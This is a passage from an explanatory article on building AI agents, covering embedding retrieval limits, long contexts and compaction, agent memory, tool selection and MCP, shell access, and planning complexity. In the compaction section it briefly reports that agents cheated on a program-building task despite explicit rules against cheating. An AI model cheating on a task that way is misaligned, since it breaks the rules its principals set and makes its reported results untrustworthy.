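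These are lower bounds, and a real system may need more dimensions, but Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the growth rate is about right. Getting close to the widest gap that any number of dimensions allows requires a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k), and that number is also sufficient. If the gap can be as small as we like, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, so pairs need only five. But the construction they analyse guarantees a gap of only about 4 × 10^−14 for 1,000 documents, which is far too small to survive ordinary rounding.

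Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test embedding models on real text. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has two correct answers, drawn from the same group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair. The leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results. With only the 46 relevant documents to search, the best model still found fewer than 60% of the answers in its top two results.

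The theorem doesn't explain these low scores, which seem to come from training. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without using any text, 12 dimensions were enough for all the pairs among 46 documents, while the models that failed had between 1,024 and 4,096. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) also distinguishes capacity from training, and describes geometric capacity as "only a ceiling". Training on similar questions barely helped in Weller and colleagues' experiment, but *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work made up much of the shortfall on LIMIT with task-specific training. The mathematical limit is real, but LIMIT mostly measures a weakness that better embedding models could reduce.

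### Ways round the limit, and what they cost

Keyword search is the oldest alternative. The standard method, BM25, scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It in effect gives every word in the vocabulary its own dimension, and it came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But it does poorly when the query and the document use different words for the same thing. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models.

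An agent can get round this by trying several wordings. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, gave agents 116 questions about long conversation histories and found that plain text search generally beat vector search, although the scores also depended heavily on the scaffold. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), GPT-5.5 with BM25 averaged 13.5 searches and 5 document reads per question.

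A search system can also store several vectors per document, usually one for each token. It matches each query vector with the most similar vector in the document and averages the similarity scores. Agarwal and colleagues proved that for some questions with m separate conditions, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with m, while the size of the multi-vector version grows only polynomially. They also built a shopping test with requests such as "black or cream, and denim or satin", usually with seven to nine conditions each. After training on similar requests, multi-vector models placed about twice as many of the right products in their top two results as single-vector models.

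Keeping a separate vector for each token takes more storage and makes scoring slower. *NeoMME* (2026) points out that the storage grows with the length of the text. A 250-token chunk with 128 numbers per token needs 32,000 numbers, about 16 times as many as a single vector with 2,048 dimensions.

The theorem limits what one query can return, but an agent can make several queries. On the circle, it can search for A and then for C. As long as each document is the best match for some query, retrieving a set of k documents takes at most k searches, however many possible sets there are. But the agent has to know what to search for, which depends on the core.

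*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that searches, reads the results and rewrites its query until it judges the results good enough. The score is nDCG@10, which gives credit for placing relevant documents high in the first ten results. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the core, the agent beat a single search with the same embedding model by 4.9 points on business documents and by 12.5 points on questions that needed more reasoning. The agent took 107 seconds per query on average, compared with 0.67 for the single search, and used about 764,000 input tokens. On the business documents, Opus 4.5 made 9.2 searches per query, while a weaker open model made 2.4 and scored lower. Repeated search also more than halved the difference between good and mediocre embedding models, so a strong core can partly make up for a weak retrieval module.

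### What happens as the context fills

If a context window holds a million tokens, a developer might skip retrieval and paste every document into the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 LIMIT questions correctly when Weller and colleagues put the 46 documents and all the questions into one prompt. But a model can accept more text than it can use well, and *ATLAS* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure these two amounts separately.

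Most models get worse as the input gets longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents, and the median model's score fell 10.4 percentage points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model didn't get worse. Much of the loss came from invented answers about things the documents never mention. Llama 3.3 70B gave such answers 42% of the time at the shorter length and 54% at the longer one.

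*SagaScale* (2026) tested models on questions about whole novels. When the novel fitted in the context window, models that read all of it beat single-search retrieval by 10.9% on average and agents that searched repeatedly by 4.4%. Accuracy fell as books got longer under all three methods, so retrieval didn't remove the problem. Unlike most models, Gemini 2.5 Pro maintained its performance on long books, which suggests that the decline is a weakness of particular models and isn't inevitable.

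The type of question matters as much as the length. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) compared tasks in which the amount of relevant material grows at different rates as the input gets longer. GPT-5 did well when it had to find one phrase in a long text. It scored 44% when it had to classify and count nearly every entry in a 131,000-token input, and 0.1% when it had to list all the pairs of entries that met some condition, even though that input was only 32,000 tokens. A thousand entries form 499,500 pairs, so in this task combinations do multiply inside a single call.

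### What summaries lose

An agent can also fill its window with its own history of tool calls and results. Most coding agents deal with this by compaction. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise its work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary.

Some loss is unavoidable when a fixed-length summary replaces an agent's history. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps tossing a coin, where no such summary can hold the result of every toss. The paper's experiments nevertheless suggest that agents can finish long tasks without keeping the entire history in context.

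Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how compaction affects performance on jobs that take hours, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when compaction was most frequent and about 0.60 when it was less frequent. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark. A plausible explanation for the stable scores is that the agents' code and results stay on disk, so a model can reread its files if compaction drops something it needs.

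Rules are different, because they may exist only in the conversation. The program-building task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth left out about two, even though the scaffold's prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The lost rules didn't cause the cheating that occurred, because it began before the first summary.

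Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A benchmark that scores only the finished program could miss this loss completely. A scaffold can easily prevent part of it by copying the original request into every new context. That is harder in a long conversation, where someone first has to recognise which of many messages contain standing instructions.

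The timing of summaries matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a research agent whose scaffold summarised at fixed intervals. One summary interrupted a line of reasoning and erased four facts the agent had verified, so the model had to guess.

### Treating a long input as data

Summaries help little when the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Zhang and colleagues proposed recursive language models for such cases. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the core only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The core writes code that searches the text or splits it into pieces, and the code can call a language model on each piece in a loop. The code stores the results in further variables, and the core receives only a short excerpt of anything the code prints. Once the core has put its answer in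 a designated variable, the scaffold returns the contents.

The tests used GPT-5 as the core and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces. Scores are percentages:

| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Recursive, one level | Recursive, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research question over 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (input too long) | 70.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
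| Classify and count entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| List all matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The improvement on pairs shows how a program can make a combinatorial task manageable. If the condition depends only on each entry's type, the models need to label only 1,000 entries, and ordinary code can compare the half a million pairs of labels with very little computation. The recursive version with one level cost $0.33 per question on this task, compared with $0.16 for GPT-5 alone. On the research questions it averaged $0.99, but the cost varied greatly between questions.

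Not all of this requires recursion. An ordinary coding agent that had the 1,000 documents in a file scored 94% on the research questions, slightly better than any recursive version. It scored only 4.8% on the pairs, whereas the recursive scaffold reached 43.9% even when the model couldn't call other models. One likely reason is that the answer is a long list, which the recursive scaffold can build in a variable instead of having the model write it out token by token.

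Training can also make models better at using this technique, so part of what began as scaffolding is becoming a learned skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the technique, and the small model's scores rose by a median of 28%. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to open a separate context for a subproblem and bring back only the answer.

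### Notes or weights

A system with a fixed model can improve with experience only through what it stores outside the model. The alternative is to keep training the model, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that external memory is more practical, because updating the weights requires training infrastructure, can make the model forget older skills, and calls for new safety tests each time. In the paper's experiments, memory improved an agent that could already search about 700 policy documents, and the accumulated memory also worked with other models.

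Asawa and colleagues tested whether systems improve over a series of related problems. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table and column names, and the layout changes halfway through. They measured gain as the improvement over the same system without memory, as a share of the improvement still possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when the scaffold kept the full history in context, and 18.2% with a notepad. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history (both about 20%), while ACE gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Each series had only tens of problems, so the results don't prove that keeping the full history would work for years.

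More memory can make a system perform worse. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model kept rewriting its stored lessons. The lessons helped at first, but eventually the system did worse than it would have with no memory. Outdated facts are one cause, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an external store moves the old conflict between keeping existing knowledge and accepting new knowledge rather than resolving it.

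An agent can also retrieve lessons meant for a different kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code from several families of task. Its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it retrieved only lessons from the same family, although the lessons were the same. That part of the problem is a retrieval error, which better organisation can fix.

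*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A system attempts 200 puzzles that use 25 rules, with long gaps before a rule returns, and receives a penalty for every example it requests and every wrong answer. It then attempts new puzzles with the same rules, and 100 puzzles with rules it has not seen. The table shows the share of these penalties that each method avoided with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, relative to the same method with its memory wiped before every puzzle.

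| What the system kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | nothing | nothing |
| Copies of the examples it had paid for | 37% | nothing |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | nothing measurable |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert guidance for both | 34% | nothing measurable |
| Weights trained to imitate the stronger model | 57% | 29% |

Retrieval was a problem as well as poor notes. The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every task when it worked for itself, but its scaffold displayed only six entries and selected them before the task was known. The model saw the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions. When Lenton and colleagues told it to write, test and store a program for each rule, it saved 74% on familiar rules. GPT-6 Luna saved 62–72% with the same guidance in three different scaffolds. So external memory can work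 well for tasks that recur in a recognisable form.

It didn't help with new rules, even though all the rules draw on the same library of basic operations. Training the weights did help, but the comparison is not entirely even, because the method needed a stronger teacher whose reasoning it could copy, and some of the gain came from learning to use the scaffold. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles inside the scaffold and 31 in a simple loop without one. After training it solved about 50, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

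A more capable model might write notes general enough to help with unfamiliar tasks. Lenton and colleagues leave this possibility open because they used mostly small models on the easiest of their three sets of puzzles. They expect that scaffolds will increasingly train the model inside them and will not need to keep an ever-growing collection of files.

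## Choosing tools from a growing catalogue

Retrieval and memory supply the core with text, but many tasks also need tools, and a large company may have thousands to choose from.

### A tool call, step by step

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an engineering post from November 2025, uses the example of a manager who asks which members of a team went over their travel budget last quarter. An agent with three tools would answer roughly like this:

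1. The scaffold puts a description of each tool into the context window. It contains the tool's name, a sentence or two about what the tool does, and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. Here one tool lists a department's members, another returns a person's expenses, and a third returns the travel limit for a job level.
2. The core picks the tool that lists members, because it needs their ID numbers before it can look up any expenses.
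3. The core outputs a request in a fixed format, usually JSON, with the tool's name and its arguments. The only argument here is the department, "engineering".
4. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result, 20 people with their IDs and job levels, to the context.
5. The core reads the result and decides what to do next. It requests the expenses of all 20 people, looks up the limits, adds up the figures and writes the answer.

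A model can choose the right tool and still pass it the wrong arguments. A schema may require a date without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding a few sample calls to the tool descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

### One connection per tool

Without a shared standard, developers must write separate code to connect each agent to each tool, so 20 agents and 100 tools need 2,000 connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, replaces these with a common format. A tool's owner writes a server, a program that lists the tool's functions and runs them on request. An agent's developer builds a client, which connects to the servers and manages the context, according to Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP*. With one server per tool,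 the same agents and tools need 120 programs, and each new tool adds one more instead of 20. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, reports that developers had built thousands of servers.

Some of the many-to-many work remains because servers use incompatible versions of the protocol and expect different credentials. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway that Alibaba Cloud built to handle these differences in one place. The company has validated it on roughly 10,000 operations from 315 cloud products.

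MCP makes tools easy to connect, but it doesn't help the core choose which one to use. It may even make that choice harder, because developers can now add tools with so little work.

### Reading, picking and combining

If an agent has 100 tools and a task takes ten steps, there are 100^10 = 10^20 possible sequences of calls, the same as the number of combinations for Simon's safe. As with the safe, the number matters little when the core can check each call before making the next.

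Even a core that always chooses well has to read the tool descriptions first. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) puts a typical description at 200 to 800 tokens. In Anthropic's example, 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything, and at that rate 1,000 tools would need almost a million. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the descriptions again at every step, although providers charge less for repeated text. The total length of the descriptions grows only in proportion to the number of tools, but it can fill the context window quickly.

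Picking the right tool is a second burden, and its difficulty depends on how many other tools look suitable. The third is combining tools, which requires the language model to put the calls in a workable order, pass each output to the next tool in the right form, and keep track of intermediate results.

### How accuracy changes with the number of tools

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* tested how well the model Qwen3.6-Plus picks a tool when all the descriptions are in its context. On ToolBench, a public benchmark, it picked the right one 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% of the time with 640. The error rate roughly tripled as the catalogue grew 43-fold, a substantial increase but far from a combinatorial explosion. With Alibaba's own tools, the descriptions no longer fitted in the context window at 752 tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) lists earlier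 studies in which accuracy also fell as the catalogue grew, including one with up to 11,100 tools.

Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, tested three models on the catalogue of a real office assistant. Many of its tools overlap, such as Gmail and Outlook, or the several tools that improve a piece of writing. They gave the models requests that described a need without naming a tool, and scored the choices by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of chosen tools that are valid) and recall (the share of valid tools that the model chose). GPT-5.4's score fell from 58.2% with 51 tools to 42.1% with 584, and the drops across the three models ranged from 16 to 23 points.

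Those figures probably exaggerate the harm to users. The average number of valid tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 as the catalogue grew, so a model that chose one good tool got a lower recall score even though one may be all the user needs. GPT-5.4's precision, which doesn't drop when a model leaves out other valid tools, fell from 68% to 60%.

The number of tools seems to matter less than how similar they are. When requests named the tool, F1 stayed above 90% at every catalogue size. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) added tools from unrelated fields until the context held 128 descriptions, and the accuracy of 14 models fell by only 2.3 points on average. Each model answered 31 questions per condition, so even that drop is uncertain.

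### Searching for tools, and sorting them into groups

A scaffold can keep most tool descriptions out of the context and give the core a tool for searching them. In Anthropic's version, the search tool takes up about 500 tokens, and each search typically loads three to five descriptions. This reduced the context used before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy on internal tests with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

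OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports a similar comparison on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers switched on. Tool search reduced token use by 47%, but accuracy stayed the same. Newer models can still need help choosing tools, though. GPT-5.4 gained about ten points from a shortlist in Gillespie and Perry's tests, where the requests were vaguer and more of the tools overlapped. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores with their full catalogue of 584 tools.

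| Tools that GPT-5.4 could choose from | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| All 584 | 42.1 |
| 20 found by keyword search | 32.8 |
| Those in groups that a model chose first | 47.9 |
| Those found by OpenAI's own tool search | 50.3 |
| 20 found by vector search | 52.5 |
| All the valid ones, plus random others to make 20 | 68.8 |

The last row is an upper bound, because it assumes a search that never misses a valid tool. Even then, the score was about ten points lower than with the smallest catalogue. Part of that drop comes from the growing number of valid tools, but Gillespie and Perry attribute some of it to confusion between similar tools. Search removes most of the reading and some of the mistakes in picking, but it can't stop the core from choosing a near-duplicate when the right description is in front of it. On 1,435 real requests, the same shortlist raised GPT-5.4's score from 27.9% to 44.4%.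 The people who labelled those requests often disagreed about which of several similar tools was best, so some of the difficulty comes from the catalogue.

The best search method depends on the catalogue. Keyword search did badly here because office tools share so much vocabulary. Cloud tools have distinctive product names, and *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* found that combining keywords with vectors led to the right choice 81.6% of the time among 3,616 tools, compared with 72.1% for vectors alone. In a comparison on real cloud traffic, a shortlist of 15 tools reduced the average time per task from 55.7 seconds to 6.2.

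Tool search is a form of retrieval, so it has the same problems, including the limit on which sets of tools a single vector query can return. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, found that a shortlist's recall fell from 65% with 200 tools to 44% with 2,000. In the first version of Rai's system, an agent that lacked a tool could keep asking for more. It completed four of ten tasks and used an average of 370,000 tokens. When Rai had the agent search the whole catalogue again and limited further requests to two, it completed nine of the ten with about a tenth of the tokens.

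Grouping the tools is another way to reduce how much the core has to read. If a developer sorts 1,000 tools into about 32 groups of 32, the core can read 32 group descriptions, choose one group, and then read its 32 tool descriptions, for a total of 64. But if the core chooses the wrong group, it can't find the right tool. In Gillespie and Perry's test, the model usually chose a single group, and its choices included the right one 83% of the time. This is probably why grouping did worse than searching the tools directly.

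Anthropic suggests a looser hierarchy, in which each tool is a file in a folder and the agent opens only the files it needs. In its example, this reduces the tokens from 150,000 to 2,000. Patel and colleagues included a simple file-based setup in their tests, and its accuracy fell by 32 points on average when they added the unrelated tools, which suggests that saving tokens can reduce accuracy. But they describe the setup as a reference point, not something that companies use, so a better design might avoid much of the loss.

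### Scores on tasks that need several tools

Benchmarks with real tools mostly test the third burden. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks that use 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools in total. Each task takes three to six calls, usually to more than one server, and the request doesn't name the tools. The reference answer is a list of factual claims, and an agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit for them. But each task shows the model only 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 plausible but unnecessary ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models choose from large catalogues.

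The best model in the January 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks. In April, Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, upgraded the model that judges the answers, began retrying calls after temporary faults, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 then scored 69.8%. Muse Spark 1.1 now leads with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2%, each give or take about two points. About 18 points of the rise therefore came from better models, and the rest came from changes to the test and the software around the model.

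Scale AI also classified the failures, averaging the results across a group of models that included much weaker ones. In 36% of failed tasks, the model never called a tool. In 26% it stopped after finishing only part of the task, and in 14% it used wrong or missing arguments. Choosing the wrong tool isn't among the four most common failure patterns Scale AI lists.

Toolathlon is harder. Its 108 tasks draw on 604 tools and take about 20 turns on average. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 54.6% on Toolathlon and 67.2% on MCP-Atlas.

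### Letting the model write code

In the travel example, the core calls the expenses tool 20 times, and more than 2,000 expense items pass through its context. In Anthropic's alternative, the core writes a short program that fetches everyone's expenses, adds them up, compares the totals with the limits, and prints only the names of people who overspent. The expense items stay outside the context. On complex research tasks, this method reduced average token use by 37%. Accuracy improved slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one internal test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark.

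Patel and colleagues compared writing code to call tools with making ordinary tool calls, using models released between November 2024 and July 2026. On 309 standard questions, code did at least as well as ordinary calls for 11 of the 14 models. The three exceptions were older OpenAI models that kept writing line breaks incorrectly, so their programs crashed. Code helped most when a task needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made all the ordinary calls when a task needed up to 70 at once, but it always left some out when the task needed 100, while a loop in code made all 100. The functions in these tests only returned their inputs, so the results show how well models write calls but not how well they use the output.

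To write a program that uses a tool's result, the core has to know in advance what form the result will take. Rai gave three small open models 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools and varied whether the tool descriptions explained what each tool returns. When writing code, Nemotron-3-Nano completed 16% of the tasks without this information and 55.5% with it. Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest of the three, improved only from 97.5% to 99.2%. So better descriptions and better models can both make tools easier to combine.

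In Rai's setup, the models that wrote code also had to search for their tools. With 2,000 tools, the ordinary method failed every time because the tool descriptions didn't fit in the context window. Using code and search, Qwen completed nine of ten tasks with about 12,000 tokens per task.

A more radical option is to drop the catalogue and give the core a shell, which can run any command or program on a computer. Mak, Suresh and colleagues tested this in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), using 174 tasks at a simulated software company and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's scores, with the average tokens per task in brackets.

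| What the agent could use | Software company | Banking, consulting and law |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, ordinary calls | 44.9% (945,000) | 41.1% (397,000) |
| Catalogue, called from code | 52.9% (406,000) | 40.1% (337,000) |
| Shell and catalogue | 67.2% (569,000) | 47.2% (396,000) |
| Shell only | 69.4% (264,000) | 48.5% (215,000) |

GPT-5.5 also did much better with a shell than with the catalogue alone, but calling the catalogue from code didn't improve its scores. Adding the catalogue to the shell made no detectable difference to either model's scores. Mak and colleagues had to write the software company's 60 tools themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap between the catalogue and the shell. Still, a core that can write its own programs may need far fewer specialised tools than the number used in calculations about large catalogues.

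However, a shell lets an agent do almost anything the computer allows, so the developer has to isolate the agent from systems it could damage. Mak and colleagues recommend using code to call tools from a fixed catalogue when security rules restrict an agent to approved actions.

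## Planning: finding a workable sequence of steps

A system with the right tools still has to use them in an order that works. The order is obvious in the financial report example, because C can't extract revenue from filings that B hasn't fetched. In harder tasks, a step that looks like progress can block a later one.

### States, actions and a goal

A planning problem has an initial state, which is a list of facts that are true at the start, and a goal, which is a list of facts that should be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

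*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives an example from Blocksworld, a family of puzzles about stacking blocks one at a time. Blocks A and B are on the table, and C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The preconditions for moving C to the table are that C is on A and nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and nothing is on A.

The first move can put C on the table, C on B, or B on C. Putting B on C achieves half the goal at once, but it leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three. Of the 31 possible sequences of three moves, only one reaches the goal, which is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

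In general, b options at each of d steps give b^d possible sequences. The number of options here varies between one and six, but a constant b of about 3.14 would also give 31 sequences. With the same b, 20 moves give about 9 billion sequences. Doubling the number of steps squares the number of sequences.

However, most of those long sequences return to earlier arrangements, because three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways. A program that records which arrangements it has already reached never has to examine more than 13. This helps less as the problem grows, since ten blocks have 59 million arrangements and 20 have about 3 × 10^20.

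Classical planners, the specialised programs for these problems, therefore use heuristics to estimate how far each state is from the goal. One heuristic estimates the distance as if actions never undid anything, which is much easier to calculate. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that this heuristic ranked problems in three domains in almost the same order as the length of their shortest plans did (average correlation 0.93, where 1 is an identical order).

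### What Bylander proved, and what he didn't

Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size (as its square or cube, for example), however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues still start from this result in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026).

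A planning problem with n facts that can each be true or false has 2^n possible states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through nearly all of them. Suppose 30 facts represent the digits of a binary counter, and the only actions add one to it. If the counter starts at zero and the goal is for every digit to be 1, the plan takes more than a billion steps, although the problem's description fits on a page.

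Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating computations with limited memory into planning problems. The facts record which symbol is in each memory position, and the actions carry out the steps of the computation. A plan exists exactly when the computation accepts its input. The translation works even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. A planner that was always fast could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which computer scientists generally assume is impossible.

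On that assumption, no method can solve every planning problem quickly. This applies to people, classical planners and single models as much as to assembled systems. But the theorem is about the worst cases, so we can't use it to judge how hard a typical task is.

A slightly modified Blocksworld is one of Bylander's easy cases. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. That takes at most two moves per block, so 20 blocks need at most 40 moves and no search, even though they can be arranged in 3 × 10^20 ways. Earlier research had shown that finding the shortest plan is much harder, so the difficulty also depends on how short the plan has to be.

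The theorem doesn't show that real tasks are easy either. Bylander found that only extremely severe restrictions guaranteed fast planning, and he thought any interesting domain would violate them. His three main easy cases seemed to need quite different algorithms, and he expected general-purpose planning to become the study of many special-purpose problems. If he was right, a general system needs either a large stock of special-purpose methods or a core that can devise them.

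### Can a language model combine facts?

A separate objection is that the core can't reliably combine even a few steps. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested the models of the time on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 4% with four-digit numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*.

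Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data, but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination it had not trained on. Training on fully worked solutions didn't help with larger problems either. The model was right more often when its training data contained the same partial calculations, which suggested that it was matching patterns and had not learned the procedure.

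In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) looked for a cause in the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the other tokens.

Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and then asks for the profession of John's mother. This is function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. A single layer has to gather all its information in one pass, so it can't first find that John's mother is Helen and then look up Helen's profession.

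The proof turns this into a problem about messages. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only needs to send "Helen". Faye doesn't know whose profession matters, so her message has to describe her entire list. If there are n people and n professions, there are n^n possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. With a shorter message, at least two lists look the same to Xavier, so he will sometimes give the wrong answer.

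The sentences about professions correspond to Faye. Because attention computes an average, these sentences together contribute only a few sums to the result. If a layer has H attention heads that each produce d numbers with p bits of precision, those sums contain H(d + 1)p bits, however many sentences there are. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits of precision, that is 66,048 bits. Such a layer must make mistakes once the lists cover more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, by the theorem, it must get at least 17% of questions about random lists wrong.

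The proof covers only models with one layer, while modern models have dozens. For deeper models, Peng and colleagues relied on an unproven conjecture about computer memory. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) removed the need for the conjecture by proving that a model with any fixed number of layers cannot compute a long enough chain of compositions, unless its layers can pass on a great deal of information.

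These impossibility proofs assume that the model answers immediately. If it first writes "John's mother is Helen", the name becomes part of the text, and the model only has to look up Helen's profession on the next pass. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought. In one composition experiment from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers without written steps mostly did no better than guessing among five answers.

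*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how much the written steps add. Without them, a transformer can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With unlimited steps, they can carry out any computation. A polynomial number of steps is still not enough for Bylander's hardest planning problems, on the usual assumption that those problems can't be solved in polynomial time.

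Long chains of compositions also need many written steps. Peng and colleagues proved that, for a single layer, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n/Hdp). This requirement is weak in practice because, for the layer in the example and ignoring constants, the formula reaches ten steps only when the function has about 6.5 million entries.

The proofs' assumptions fit even less well when the core can call other programs. A database can look up Helen and then her profession, and a calculator can multiply numbers of any length, so the core only has to write the right request. The proofs are correct about the limits of what a model can do in one pass, but they mostly don't apply to a core that can write notes and use tools.

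The experiments in *Faith and Fate* are harder to dismiss, because some of the models wrote out their steps and still failed on larger problems. Theory can't settle whether better training would fix this, because it describes what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may never reach that setting.

### Frontier models against classical planners

In early 2024, language models did poorly on tests of planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 600 small Blocksworld problems. The best, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59%. No model solved more than 5% when the actions and objects were given misleading names, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

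Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on much harder problems. The earlier Blocksworld tests used at most five blocks and 16 steps, while the new ones had up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, delivery routes, elevators and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The models received a formal description of each task and had one attempt without tools. Classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task. The program VAL checked the models' plans step by step.

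| Planner or model | Solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

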